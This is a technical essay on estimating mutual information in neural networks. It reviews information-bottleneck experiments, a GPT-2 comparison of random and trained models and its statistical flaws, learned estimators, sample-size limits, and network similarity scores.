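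Two further tests varied only the bins. In the first, Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the weighted sum that enters tanh, which makes them very narrow in tanh's output near −1 and 1. Most layers of the same network then showed no compression. In the second, they binned at the full precision of the computer's numbers, and mutual information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training. It fell only in the smallest, deepest layers, near the end of training, when tanh's outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different values to the same number.

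These scores also break the data processing inequality. In the earlier example, 0.41 and 0.43 share a bin and score 0 bits, but a following layer that multiplies them by 5 scores 1 bit. The inequality holds for the exact activations but not for the bins, because the next layer receives the exact activations, not their bins. A rise in score from one layer to the next therefore does not mean that the later layer has created information.

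Saxe and colleagues also doubted the rest of the theory. Networks compressed about as much when each training step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and a tanh network trained on less data overfitted while compressing. A linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones gained information about its input overall, but its information about the useless inputs rose early and then fell. It fell while the network was learning the useful inputs, not in a separate later phase. Total information can therefore rise while a layer becomes more selective, so comparing totals before and after training can mislead in this way too.

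The original authors replied in 2017, while the critique was still under public review on OpenReview. They accused the critics of not knowing "how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. The critics tried two more estimators and still did not find the phases. Another group later found them with its own estimator. Better estimation could not have settled the disagreement, because the exact mutual information for a tanh network is constant or infinite. Saxe and colleagues could calculate the mutual information exactly for a linear network with assumed Gaussian noise, but the result still depended on the noise they had assumed.

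### Noise inside the network, and clusters

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and use, so later layers receive the noisy values. The mutual information is then a finite property of the network that actually runs, and the data processing inequality holds. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 did little harm, giving 51 errors compared with about 50 without noise, but a standard deviation of 0.5 gave about 2,200.

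To estimate the information in a layer, the method passes every input through the network and records the layer's activations just before the layer adds its own noise. It centres a Gaussian with the noise's width on each recorded point. The average of these Gaussians approximates the distribution of the layer's noisy output, and the method computes its entropy by random sampling. It then runs each input repeatedly with fresh noise in the earlier layers to find the entropy that remains when the input is known. Subtracting the average of these per-input entropies from the entropy of the layer's output gives the mutual information.

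The estimate provably approaches the true value, but the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of units. For one small network, the theory called for 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of 10% of the graph's height. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that using more did not change the result.

One example is a single tanh unit that receives the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and has to separate 3 from the rest. Its weight starts at zero, so all four activations are equal and the mutual information is zero. As the weight grows, the activations move apart and the mutual information rises towards 2 bits. Then the activations for the other three inputs approach the lower limit of tanh and merge, and the mutual information falls to 0.81 bits. With more noise, those three activations are never distinguishable, so the mutual information only rises. Whether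 the unit compresses therefore depends on the noise level, even with the same weights and inputs.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a noisy version of the Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby network. The score rose while the activations spread out and fell when inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters. They then added a training penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input. Few units reached the limits of tanh, no tight clusters formed, and the compression vanished apart from small early fluctuations. Accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty.

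They also plotted the binned score of the original network, without noise, for several bin sizes. With wide bins, the curves rise and fall during training. As the bins shrink, the curves flatten out at the logarithm of 4,096, which is 8.3 nats or 12 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring clustering, which fits the geometric reading in Geiger's review. Training does cause clustering, and people who study learned representations have good reason to measure it, but a layer can cluster inputs and still hold all the information about them.

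Compression does not require units that saturate at both ends. The tanh curves in the dispute come mostly from saturation, but ReLU networks can compress too. Goldfeld and colleagues built a small network with leaky ReLU units, which never level off, and its score fell as inputs of one class bunched together. Their linear network also compressed, by projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters.

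Binning fails in another way in wide layers, where almost every input gets its own pattern of bins. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and used two bins per unit, one for negative activations and one for positive. The score for 10,000 images stayed at about 9.21 nats, the logarithm of 10,000, throughout training, because a layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns of signs, far more than the number of images. GPT-2 small's much wider residual stream would presumably behave the same way. The distances between activations revealed more than the score did. In the deeper, fully connected layers, one epoch of training was enough to separate the distances between images of the same digit from those between images of different digits.

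### Random weights at different scales

All these experiments follow networks through training, where the scale of the weights changes as the network learns. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues isolated the effect of scale by using untrained networks with two layers of 1,000 units and random Gaussian weights. They gave the weights a standard deviation of σ/√1000 and varied σ from 0.1 to 10, a range around the value usually recommended at initialisation. They added noise of variance 0.00001 just before the activation function.

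A formula from statistical physics gives the entropy of such layers, and Gabrié and colleagues proved that it is exact in this two-layer case as the layers become very wide. With linear units and with ReLU, the entropy only rises as σ increases. With hardtanh, which clips its input to between −1 and 1, the entropy rises to a maximum and then falls. The mutual information with the input behaves the same way. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution can therefore produce, in untrained networks, the rise and fall that others had seen during training.

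With noise this small, doubling all the weights of a linear layer adds nearly 1 bit of mutual information per unit, or close to 1,000 bits for the whole layer. So it makes little sense to ask how much information, in this sense, a random network passes on without specifying σ. Gabrié and colleagues call their own choice of noise "inevitably somewhat arbitrary".

They also used the formula to check two sample-based estimators, which the critics had used in the OpenReview dispute. With 1,000 samples, both followed the general trend in the linear and hardtanh networks but gave values that were too high. With ReLU, their entropy estimates grew as fast as in a linear network, but the true rate was half that because a ReLU unit is off for half its inputs.

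Gabrié and colleagues trained only part of each weight matrix so that the formula would remain usable. In one classification task, information about the input fell in every hidden layer with both ReLU and hardtanh, sometimes after a short initial rise. In a linear regression task, it rose throughout. They found no clear link between compression and generalisation.

### Networks that really round

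Lorenzen and colleagues removed the arbitrary choice by training networks that round their own activations. At 8 bits, each unit has 256 possible values and passes the rounded value to the next layer, so the mutual information can be computed exactly. They retrained the Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby network this way 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU.

With tanh, mutual information stayed high and almost constant in most layers, and only the last hidden layer and the output layer compressed. With ReLU, only the output layer compressed. These results largely support the critics, but the compression in the last hidden tanh layer and in the output was not a measurement artefact, because the rounding was part of the computation. The output layer could never have reached 12 bits, because its two values always add up to 1 and so amount to a single 8-bit number.

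The results still depend on numerical precision. Networks using 32-bit numbers lost almost no information between layers, while those using 4-bit numbers lost more and fitted the data less well. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues obtained informative values only when the network included a layer of two units, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but nearly all their layers had the maximum mutual information throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the exact analysis is of limited use for practical networks.

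Their rounding avoids the simplest problem of scale. The program tracks the smallest and largest activation in each layer and spaces the 256 levels evenly between them, so multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 5 also stretches the levels and should not change the score. However, one extreme activation could stretch the levels so far that the ordinary activations share only a few of them.

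### Language models during pretraining

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied a softer form of binning to language models. They follow OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions from pretraining (the long first stage of training, on predicting text), and concentrate on the version with 7 billion parameters. Their estimate works as follows:

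1. Run 10,000 text samples from C4, a large crawl of the web, through the model and collect the vector for each token at each layer.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
3. Draw 100 reference directions at random and compute the cosine between each token's vector and each of them (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular).
4. Divide the cosines by a small number called the temperature and convert them into 100 positive shares that add up to 1, with the nearest reference directions getting the largest shares.
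5. Average the shares over all tokens and take the entropy of the result. Divide it by log 100, so that the maximum is 1, and average over the layers.
6. Repeat the calculation separately for the vectors that have the same input label, such as the same current token. Average these entropies, weighting each label by its frequency, and subtract the average from the overall entropy.

The difference is the model's information about the input. Using the tokens that follow as labels gives its information about the output. The input here is the current token or a run of up to four tokens ending with it, whereas in the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues it was the whole prompt. Under that theorem, the exact information about these tokens is also the same before and after training. The soft version can change because it measures how distinctive the directions of a token's vectors are at the chosen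 resolution.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Conklin and colleagues report both phases seen in earlier work. The information about the output rises first, and then the information about the input declines slowly for most of pretraining, starting around when the prediction error levels off. The ratio of output to input information moves towards 1, which they treat as optimal compression. They plot the phases but do not state the values at which each starts and ends. Across the finished models they tested, the information about the current token was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

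They also don't say whether the first point on the curve is the untrained network. If that point comes from a partly trained model, the curve doesn't show the value for random weights, and the early rise could have started from any value. Their evidence is about changes during pretraining and can't settle Wentworth's claim about the network before training.

The phases also vary between models. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model behaved like the 7-billion one, but the 1-billion model went through the first phase and then oscillated, drifting slowly away from the supposed optimum. A 6.9-billion-parameter model from another family, Pythia, was still expanding late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to insufficient training data.

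They then compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks. Models with less information about the current token tended to do better, with a rank correlation of −0.38. Information about the output had almost no relation to performance (0.08), while the ratio of the two had a correlation of 0.52. A separate score, for how well the vectors distinguish answers that people preferred from answers they rejected, had a correlation of 0.76. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions. These correlations suggest that the score reflects something relevant to performance, but because they only compare finished models, they do not show that compression causes good performance or that an untrained model lacks information.

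The simple form of the objection about scale does not apply here, because dividing each vector by its length removes any overall scaling. The resolution still depends on the temperature and the number of reference directions. Conklin and colleagues set the temperature with a formula based on the dimension of the model's vectors and the number of reference directions. When they repeated the analysis of the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 directions instead of 100, the values changed slightly but the two phases remained. The phases also appeared on two other datasets.

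A related objection does apply, because a reversible change can alter the angles between vectors. Take two perpendicular vectors of length 1, whose cosine is 0, and add to both the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to each. Their cosine becomes 0.99, although subtracting the added vector would restore them exactly. If training gave all the activations a large common part, the score could fall with no loss of information. Comparisons between a random model and a trained one should therefore be repeated after subtracting each model's average activation vector, to see whether the difference remains.

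### What the score measures, and what to report with it

A binned or noisy score measures how well one could distinguish the inputs by reading the activations at a given resolution. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinct at that resolution. If the noise or rounding is part of the network, the score is also the mutual information in the network as it runs. If the researcher added it afterwards, the score describes how the activations are spread out, and a fall usually means that they are clustering.

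A low score at initialisation would be weak evidence for the scarce channels hypothesis. It would show that different inputs produce similar activations by the chosen standard, but in a network without noise, a later layer can enlarge a small difference with larger weights. Wentworth's argument depends on how much training it takes to find those weights, which the score does not measure.

A binned or noisy score needs the following details before anyone can use it to compare a random network with a trained one:

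- the edges of the bins, or the size of the noise and whether it enters before or after the activation function
- whether the bins stay fixed or stretch with the range of the activations
- the typical size of the activations in both networks
- the inputs, and the number of random initialisations and training runs
- the two ceilings on a binned score, which are log n for n equally likely inputs and d log m for d units with m bins each
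- the scores at several bin widths or noise levels, since the sign of the difference may depend on them

A simple control is to scale up the random network's weights until its activations are about as large as the trained network's, then recompute its score. If most of the gap between the two networks' scores disappears, the original difference came mainly from the size of the weights.

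## Estimating it from correlations: the GPT-2 measurement

Correlations give a finite estimate of mutual information without choosing bins or noise. If two sets of activations jointly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, their correlations determine their mutual information exactly. Wentworth suggested correlations as a quick substitute, and MadHatter used them to get figures for GPT-2, the only measurements of mutual information in that discussion. The method probably accounts for most of the figures' size, so they are weaker evidence against the scarce channels hypothesis than they look.

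### The Gaussian formula

Let X be the activation vector of one network and Y that of another, for the same inputs. The covariance matrix A records how much each entry of X varies and how each pair of entries varies together. B does the same for Y, and C for the two vectors joined end to end. If the joined vector is Gaussian, then

I(X;Y) = ½ ln(det A · det B / det C),

in nats. The determinant of a covariance matrix reflects the volume over which the values spread. If X and Y are independent, det C equals det A times det B, so the logarithm is zero. Any correlation between them squeezes the joint distribution into a smaller volume and raises the result.

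The same number follows from the canonical correlations. Take the direction in X and the direction in Y whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs, and call their correlation ρ₁. Then take the best-matched pair among the directions uncorrelated with those already chosen, and continue until one of the vectors has no directions left. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, derive the formula in this form:

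I(X;Y) = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²).

For a single canonical correlation of 0.9, 1 − ρ² is 0.19 and the mutual information is 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits. A correlation of 0.1 contributes only 0.005 nats, so about 165 of them are needed to match one of 0.9. The total mutual information alone therefore doesn't show whether two networks share one strong signal or many weak ones.

One advantage of the formula over binning is that larger weights can't raise the score merely by spreading the activations out. Multiplying all of a network's activations by 5, or applying any other invertible linear map to them, leaves the canonical correlations unchanged.

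The disadvantage is that the formula assumes the variables are Gaussian. Suppose X and Y are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and we replace Y with its cube. Cubing is reversible, so the exact mutual information is still 0.83 nats. But the correlation drops to 0.70, so the formula gives 0.33 nats.

The formula can also overestimate mutual information. If X and Y are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree 95% of the time, their correlation is again 0.9. The formula therefore gives 1.2 bits, although neither variable has more than 1 bit of entropy. The true value is 0.71 bits. If they always agreed, the formula would give infinity, while the true value would be 1 bit. This kind of error matters for GPT-2 because language models read discrete tokens.

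Abdelaleem and colleagues found the upward error in an experiment that resembles the GPT-2 comparison. They took ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with known mutual information and passed the two sides through separate random networks with 500 outputs each. The estimate rose without bound as they included more canonical pairs, because the formula treated the nonlinear relationship as more and more linear ones. When they instead copied each variable 50 times, which is a linear operation, the formula recovered the true value.

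### MadHatter's figures

MadHatter compared a randomly initialised model the size of GPT-2 small with the trained GPT-2 small, which he used as a stand-in for knowledge of the environment. At each stage of the residual stream, he approximated the two models' activations as Gaussian and computed their mutual information from the covariances.

| Point in the residual stream | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Entering layer 1 | 142.3 |
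| Entering layer 2 | 123.3 |
| Entering layer 3 | 115.3 |
| Entering layer 4 | 109.1 |
| Entering layer 5 | 105.7 |
| Entering layer 6 | 103.3 |
| Entering layer 7 | 102.6 |
| Entering layer 8 | 102.1 |
| Entering layer 9 | 102.0 |
| Entering layer 10 | 101.7 |
| Entering layer 11 | 101.4 |
| Entering layer 12 | 99.6 |
| Leaving layer 12 | 97.7 |

He gave no unit, but most software uses natural logarithms, so the figures are probably in nats. The random model's final vectors, after twelve layers of random weights, would then share 141 bits of information with the trained model's. That is hard to reconcile with a network that discards approximately all information.

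MadHatter didn't draw this conclusion. He thought the numbers looked rather high and wasn't sure how valid they were. In a follow-up he wrote that he couldn't tell whether the effect was real or "just approximation error in the empirical covariance". The estimate fell as he used more data points, although it seemed to be levelling off above zero. Wentworth replied about the structure of the covariance matrix, and nobody in the thread tested the figures further. The calculations below are not from the thread and need only MadHatter's table and the dimensions of GPT-2 small.

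### A ceiling at the first layer

The vector that enters GPT-2's first layer is the sum of an embedding for the current token and an embedding for its position, so it doesn't yet depend on any other token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, or about 51 million combinations. If each token position in the text is one sample, the vector's entropy in either model is at most log₂(50,257 × 1,024) = 25.6 bits, or 17.8 nats.

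That is also a ceiling on their mutual information. The true value must be lower, because real text uses some tokens far more often than others. MadHatter's 142.3 can't be the mutual information between these vectors, because it is eight times the ceiling if it is in nats and more than five times if it is in bits.

However, an oddity in his output affects this argument. For each of the twelve layers, he listed one value for the residual stream as it enters the layer and another for the stream after attention has added its output, and the two values agree to every printed digit.

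A software error is the most likely reason that the mutual information is the same before and after attention. The program may have read the same stored numbers twice, or adding attention's output may have overwritten the stored "before" vectors with the "after" ones. The mutual information could also stay the same if attention added nothing in either model, but the trained GPT-2 depends on attention to use earlier words. The Gaussian formula would also give equal values if attention only applied an invertible linear map to each vector, but attention mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens.

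If the program overwrote them, the value of 142.3 was computed from vectors that already depend on the preceding text. The upper limit is then the entropy of all the text so far, which can be hundreds of bits, so 142.3 is possible. Anyone repeating the measurement can check this by adding the two embeddings by hand and computing the first value from the sums.

### Chance correlations

MadHatter suspected sampling error, and its size is easy to work out. Two unrelated series of n numbers usually show some correlation by chance, and its square is about 1/n on average. A pair of 768-entry vectors offers 768 × 768 = 589,824 combinations of one direction from each. By the formula, each combination adds about half its squared correlation, so two independent Gaussian vectors score about

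768²/(2n) nats

when the true value is zero. That is 29 nats for 10,000 samples and 3 nats for 100,000. With few samples the approximation is too low, and a fuller calculation gives 32 nats for 10,000.

By the fuller calculation, two unrelated networks would score 97.7 with about 3,800 samples. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so four full passages would supply more than that. MadHatter doesn't give his sample size in his comments, but a quick experiment could easily have used a few thousand samples. His score fell when he used more data, which confirms that at least part of it was noise.

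The estimate fell from 142.3 to 97.7 through the network, which must be due to a change in the activations rather than sampling noise. For independent Gaussian vectors, the noise depends on the number of samples and the number of entries, and both are the same at every layer.

### Why the estimate could level off above zero

Even unlimited text wouldn't bring the estimate down to zero, because both models receive the same tokens. In a language of three tokens, for example, two networks might each assign every token an arbitrary point in a plane. The points form a triangle in each network, and a linear map followed by a shift can turn any triangle into any other. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1 and the formula gives infinity, although the two sets of points have nothing in common except the tokens they represent. The true mutual information is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

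In 768 dimensions, the same perfect match is possible for up to 769 tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257, so the match can only be partial. If all the tokens were equally common and each network gave them independent Gaussian codes, an endless text would only repeat the same 50,257 pairs of vectors, so the estimate would settle at the value for 50,257 independent samples, which is about 6 nats.

Real text should settle at a higher value because a few hundred common tokens make up much of it, and 768 directions can match most of those tokens closely. It is hard to say how much higher without running the experiment, but shared tokens are enough to explain the plateau MadHatter saw.

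This would also explain the fall with depth. In later layers each vector depends on the preceding text as well as the current token, and the two models combine that text in different ways. The same token no longer produces the same pair of vectors each time, so the linear match gets worse.

The exact mutual information should rise or stay level with depth, while the Gaussian estimate falls. By the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, each model's vector identifies the whole text so far, which has at least as much entropy as the current token and position alone. MadHatter's table seems to track how well a linear map can match the two models, which is closer to a similarity score than to a measure of information.

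A high score at a single position is also no evidence that signals travel between distant parts of the network. Each token's own embedding stays in the residual stream, so two models can both encode the current token's identity at the final layer even if no information has moved between positions.

### One channel or many

Wentworth was more interested in the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix than in the total. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the values along different directions are uncorrelated.

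Wentworth argued that if one to three eigenvalues dominate, the network has only that many main channels, which touch nearly every part of it, and the parts are otherwise roughly independent. The clearest case is one large eigenvalue with all the others equal, which he read as a single big channel. If the eigenvalues decline slowly, and no reordering of the entries splits the matrix into separate blocks, then many medium-sized signals each spread over a medium-sized part of the system. Any such part would carry many signals and be hard to isolate, so the network would have many channels but few modules.

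MadHatter reported that the covariance matrix of the residual stream had a few large eigenvalues. He thought every possible channel was open, and that the eigenvalues were uneven because the channels tended to point in similar average directions, not because there were few channels.

He based this on how a transformer works at initialisation, when attention is close to uniform. Each attention operation then roughly averages the vectors at all previous tokens and multiplies the average by two weight matrices. The singular values of those matrices, which measure how strongly they pass on different directions, decline slowly. The MLP in each layer makes small, fairly random changes to the current token's vector. If this description is right, a change at any point has a small effect on everything downstream.

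Wentworth answered that separate channels should carry roughly independent information. If the signals on many channels are highly correlated, they are approximately the same signal, so there is really only one channel.

Wentworth is right that a hundred copies of one signal carry no more information than one copy, but eigenvalues aren't a safe way to count signals, because they depend on scale. Suppose a network passes on two independent signals without noise, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the other of 1. The eigenvalues are 10,000 and 1, which looks like a single channel. If a later layer multiplies the weaker signal by 100, the eigenvalues become equal, although the number of signals hasn't changed.

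Uniform attention produces this kind of imbalance. At the thousandth token, each earlier token contributes about a thousandth of the average. If the earlier vectors vary independently, the variance of their average is about a thousandth of that of a single vector, before the weight matrices rescale it. The current token would then dominate the large eigenvalues, and the rest of the text would contribute mainly to the small ones. Wentworth could therefore say that the network passes on almost nothing, and MadHatter that it passes on a little of everything, while both describe the same activations.

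The covariance matrix may also be the wrong one to use, because it shows how the 768 entries of the residual stream vary together at one position. A channel, in Wentworth's sense, runs between places, so the relevant correlations are between the activations at one place and those at another. The canonical correlations between two positions would give a better count because they ignore scale, but only those above chance level should be included, and they capture only linear relationships. MadHatter also examined how a small change to an early vector affects a later one, which tests the same idea more directly.

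### A sounder procedure

It wouldn't take much to turn MadHatter's measurement into a proper test:

1. Take one token position from each of many separate documents, and use the same position every time. Neighbouring positions share most of their preceding text, so they are worth less than independent samples. Using a single position stops position itself from adding to the correlation.
2. Compute the score for the real pairs, then shuffle the pairs so that the random model's vector for one document goes with the trained model's vector for another. The true mutual information of shuffled pairs is zero, so whatever score remains is the null baseline. Repeat the shuffle several times to see how much the baseline varies.
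3. Find the canonical directions on half of the documents and compute their correlations on the other half.
4. Repeat the calculation with a half, a quarter and an eighth of the documents, and plot the score against 1/n.
5. Repeat everything with at least two random seeds, meaning two separate draws of the random weights, and also compare the two random models with each other.

The held-out documents in step 3 remove most of the noise, because directions that matched only by chance won't match on new text. With 10,000 held-out documents, 768 unrelated pairs of directions would contribute about 0.04 nats in total. They would contribute about 30 nats if the same 10,000 documents were used both to find the directions and to measure the correlations, so the ordinary score tends to be too high. The held-out score tends to be too low, because the directions are never quite the best ones.

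The plot in step 4 should approach a straight line as n grows, and the line's value at 1/n = 0 estimates the score for unlimited data. This only works with enough data. For two unrelated 768-entry Gaussian vectors, the true value is 0. They score about 70 nats at 5,000 samples and 32 at 10,000, so a line through those points gives −6 at 1/n = 0. At 50,000 and 100,000 samples they score 6.0 and 3.0, and the line gives about 0. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend a similar check for any estimator, splitting the data into up to ten parts. They advise reporting that the estimate failed if the plot curves strongly.

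Comparing two random models matters because neither has learned anything. If they score as highly with each other as either does with the trained GPT-2, the score reflects their common input and is not evidence of learned knowledge. If the trained model scores clearly higher with each of them, training has moved its activations towards something a random network already represents. That result would be more interesting, but MadHatter's table can't show it.

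Another shuffle would deal with the problem of shared tokens by pairing only documents that have the same token at the chosen position. The shuffled pairs would still share that token but not the earlier text. The difference between the real score and the shuffled score would therefore come from the earlier text, whose information had to move from earlier positions to the chosen one. This shuffle needs many examples of each token, so it would work best with a few common tokens.

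### Estimators that learn the relationship

All of these controls still rely on the Gaussian assumption. Learned estimators avoid it by training a separate network, called a critic, on pairs of vectors (x, y). InfoNCE, a common estimator, trains the critic on batches of N pairs to identify the true partner of each x among the N candidates. The better the critic does this, the higher the estimate of mutual information.

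With batches of N pairs, an InfoNCE estimate can't exceed log N, because picking one item out of N reveals no more than that. For batches of 128 pairs, the limit is 7 bits. An estimate of 25.6 bits, the ceiling at GPT-2's first layer, would require batches of about 51 million pairs. Another estimator, SMILE, has no such limit, but Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it dramatically overestimated a true value of 8 bits as the dataset grew. They got accurate results at 8 bits by adding noise to the critic's internal summaries of x and y, which stops the critic from memorising individual samples.

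They also propose stopping training when the critic's score on new pairs peaks, and reporting its training score at that point. A critic that trains for too long learns chance patterns in its data, so its score on the training pairs keeps rising while its score on new pairs falls sharply. Combined with the data splitting described above, this rule gives an estimate with error bars.

Their most relevant results use the same kind of random networks on which the canonical correlations failed. Ten hidden variables on each side shared 4 bits of information, and a separate random network turned each side's variables into 500 numbers. The learned estimators recovered the 4 bits almost exactly from 256 samples. So a random network's scrambling doesn't always prevent us from estimating how much information passed through it, at least when that information is simple.

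With 100 hidden variables and the same 4 bits, the estimate recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 variables it stayed far below the true value. In a simplified Gaussian model, the number of samples needed to detect any information grows as the square of the number of hidden variables divided by the information they share. Describing what two language models share about a passage of text probably takes many more than ten variables, though it isn't clear how many.

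Building the critic on a pretrained network can reduce the amount of data required. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this on pairs of noisy photographs from the same category. The estimate was still rising at about 100,000 samples when they trained the whole critic from scratch, but it settled quickly, at about 3 bits for ten categories, when they used a pretrained image network. This shortcut is risky for comparing random and trained networks, because the critic's pretraining could let it detect structure in random activations that nothing in the random network could use.

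In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information. Given a new dataset, the network directly predicts the mutual information and an uncertainty interval. It needs about half as many samples as the next best method they tested. But they designed it for 10 to 500 samples and vectors of 2 to 32 entries, so GPT-2's 768-entry vectors would have to be compressed drastically first.

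Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, seek a compromise between the Gaussian formula and an unrestricted network. They use flexible models to describe how each vector varies on its own, and a simpler model, a mixture of Gaussian relationships, to describe how the two vary together. They use held-out data to choose the number of Gaussians in the mixture. This method would handle the example of the cubed variable, where the only problem was the shape of the individual distributions. Applying it to GPT-2 would still require good models of two 768-dimensional distributions.

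*FMMI* (Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why high mutual information is hard to estimate with a critic, which is trained to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. When the two vectors share a lot of information, real and shuffled pairs look so different that the critic can separate them without learning exactly how different they are. *FMMI* instead trains a network to move shuffled pairs gradually until they look like real ones, and calculates the mutual information from how much this movement compresses the space on average. It reports good results on high-dimensional data with high mutual information.

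### What no estimator can guarantee

The number of samples limits how large a lower bound on mutual information any estimator can guarantee. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that takes N samples and returns a certified lower bound, meaning a value that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that when N is at least 50, such a method returns no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time.

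The limit is 28 nats for 100,000 samples and 33 nats for a million. A method would need about 10²⁰ samples to certify the 97.7 nats at the end of MadHatter's table. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the general result that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the mutual information.

The proof rests on a counting problem. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from a hat, putting each one back, and never sees the same ticket twice. The hat might hold a million tickets, which makes the entropy of a draw about 20 bits, or a quadrillion, which makes it about 50. Both hats often produce 1,000 draws without a repeat, and the draws give no other way to tell them apart, so a reliable lower bound on the entropy can't be much above 20 bits.

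McAllester and Stratos turn this into a general argument. For any distribution over a very large number of values, they construct a second one, with only on the order of N² values, that N samples will rarely distinguish from the first. The entropy of the second distribution is at most about 2 ln N. A valid method must return a low bound for the second distribution, so it must usually return a low bound for the first too. The mutual information between two discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either, so the limit on certifying entropy also applies to mutual information. It extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the highest value any choice of bins can give.

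The words "whatever the distribution" are essential because the Gaussian formula can give hundreds of nats from a modest sample by assuming the shape of the distribution. The answer is correct if that assumption holds and there is enough data to estimate the covariances. The assumption is wrong for token codes, and the result does not show the error.

The theorem also allows estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average prediction loss from the first's. For two 128-entry Gaussian vectors with 106.3 nats of mutual information, their method estimated 104.2 nats, while InfoNCE gave 4.85, its maximum with batches of 128. Their method estimated 55 bits for sentences and their German translations, and 120 bits for pairs of related news articles. With shuffled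 pairs, it gave about −2 and −3 bits, close to the true value of zero.

The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because either model may predict badly. It is too low if the model that uses Y is the weaker one, and too high if the model of X alone is weaker. A large estimate is therefore good evidence of shared information only when the shuffled pairs score near zero and better models don't change the estimate much.

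## Scoring how similar a random and a trained network are

MadHatter measured the overlap between two networks as an amount of information. Researchers more often run both networks on the same inputs and compute a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1, from their activations. These scores avoid some of the problems with mutual information, but random networks often score well too, for reasons that have little to do with how information travels.

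### The information ratio

During a research sprint that Wentworth ran in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, one team tried to build a similarity score from mutual information. Wentworth had asked participants to make precise the idea that training favours networks that compress their data, because compression leaves more weights free to vary. The team worked on one part of this, defining when two settings of a network's weights do the same thing internally.

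They first considered the mutual information between two whole networks, but decided that this either made no sense or would require training billions of networks. So they compared layers instead. For two layers with activations x and y, they defined the information ratio as

IR(x,y) = I(x;y) / H(x,y),

where the joint entropy H(x,y) equals H(x) + H(y) − I(x;y). The ratio is 1 when each layer's activations determine the other's. In the earlier three-digit example, the scrambler and the network that outputs only the first digit share 1 bit out of a joint entropy of 3, so their ratio is 1/3.

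The team trained small networks on two tasks with five-bit inputs. The simple task was to copy the first bit, and the complex task was to memorise a randomly chosen label for each of the 32 inputs. The team expected networks trained on the complex task to resemble one another more, reasoning that there are many ways to copy a bit but that the only way to memorise the labels is to store a lookup table. They counted two activation vectors as equal if their entries differed by no more than 0.00001 on average. They used 200 networks per task to measure information about the input, and 20 per task to compare corresponding layers.

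The results were unclear. Some networks trained on the simple task discarded more of the input than any trained on the complex task. In the final layers, the least information that any two networks shared was slightly higher for the complex task, as the team had predicted, but the graphs for that task were also messier. The team counted the results as evidence against their theory, and as stronger evidence that they had designed a poor experiment. They said they had tested "a proxy for a theory with a proxy for a result". Their theory was about which changes to an algorithm leave it essentially the same, and they needed several doubtful steps to derive a prediction about shared bits from it. They also hadn't decided beforehand what each possible result would mean.

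Another problem is that the tolerance makes the ratio depend on when training stops, though without it nearly every ratio would be 1, for trained and random networks alike. If the loss is a mean squared error, a loss of 0.00001 leaves typical output errors of about 0.003, which is 300 times the tolerance. Two outputs that should both be 1 could then count as different, and further training could make them count as equal. One team member later described the choice of loss threshold as pretty random.

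The team scored whole networks by averaging the ratio over every pair of layers, including pairs at different depths. They noted that a network therefore doesn't get the highest score against itself. For example, a trained network whose three layers carry 3, 3 and 1 bits about a three-bit input would score 0.70 against itself but 0.78 against an untrained network that keeps all 3 bits at every layer.

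*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) describes a similar comparison on image classifiers, using a measure based on canonical correlations. Contrary to what the team expected, networks trained on the true labels ended up more alike than networks that had memorised random labels. The memorising networks were as similar to each other as they were to a network trained on the true labels, which suggests that there are many ways to memorise.

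### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues rejected mutual information for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), partly because in a fully invertible network it equals the entropy of the input for every pair of layers. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. CKA has become one of the most popular similarity scores.

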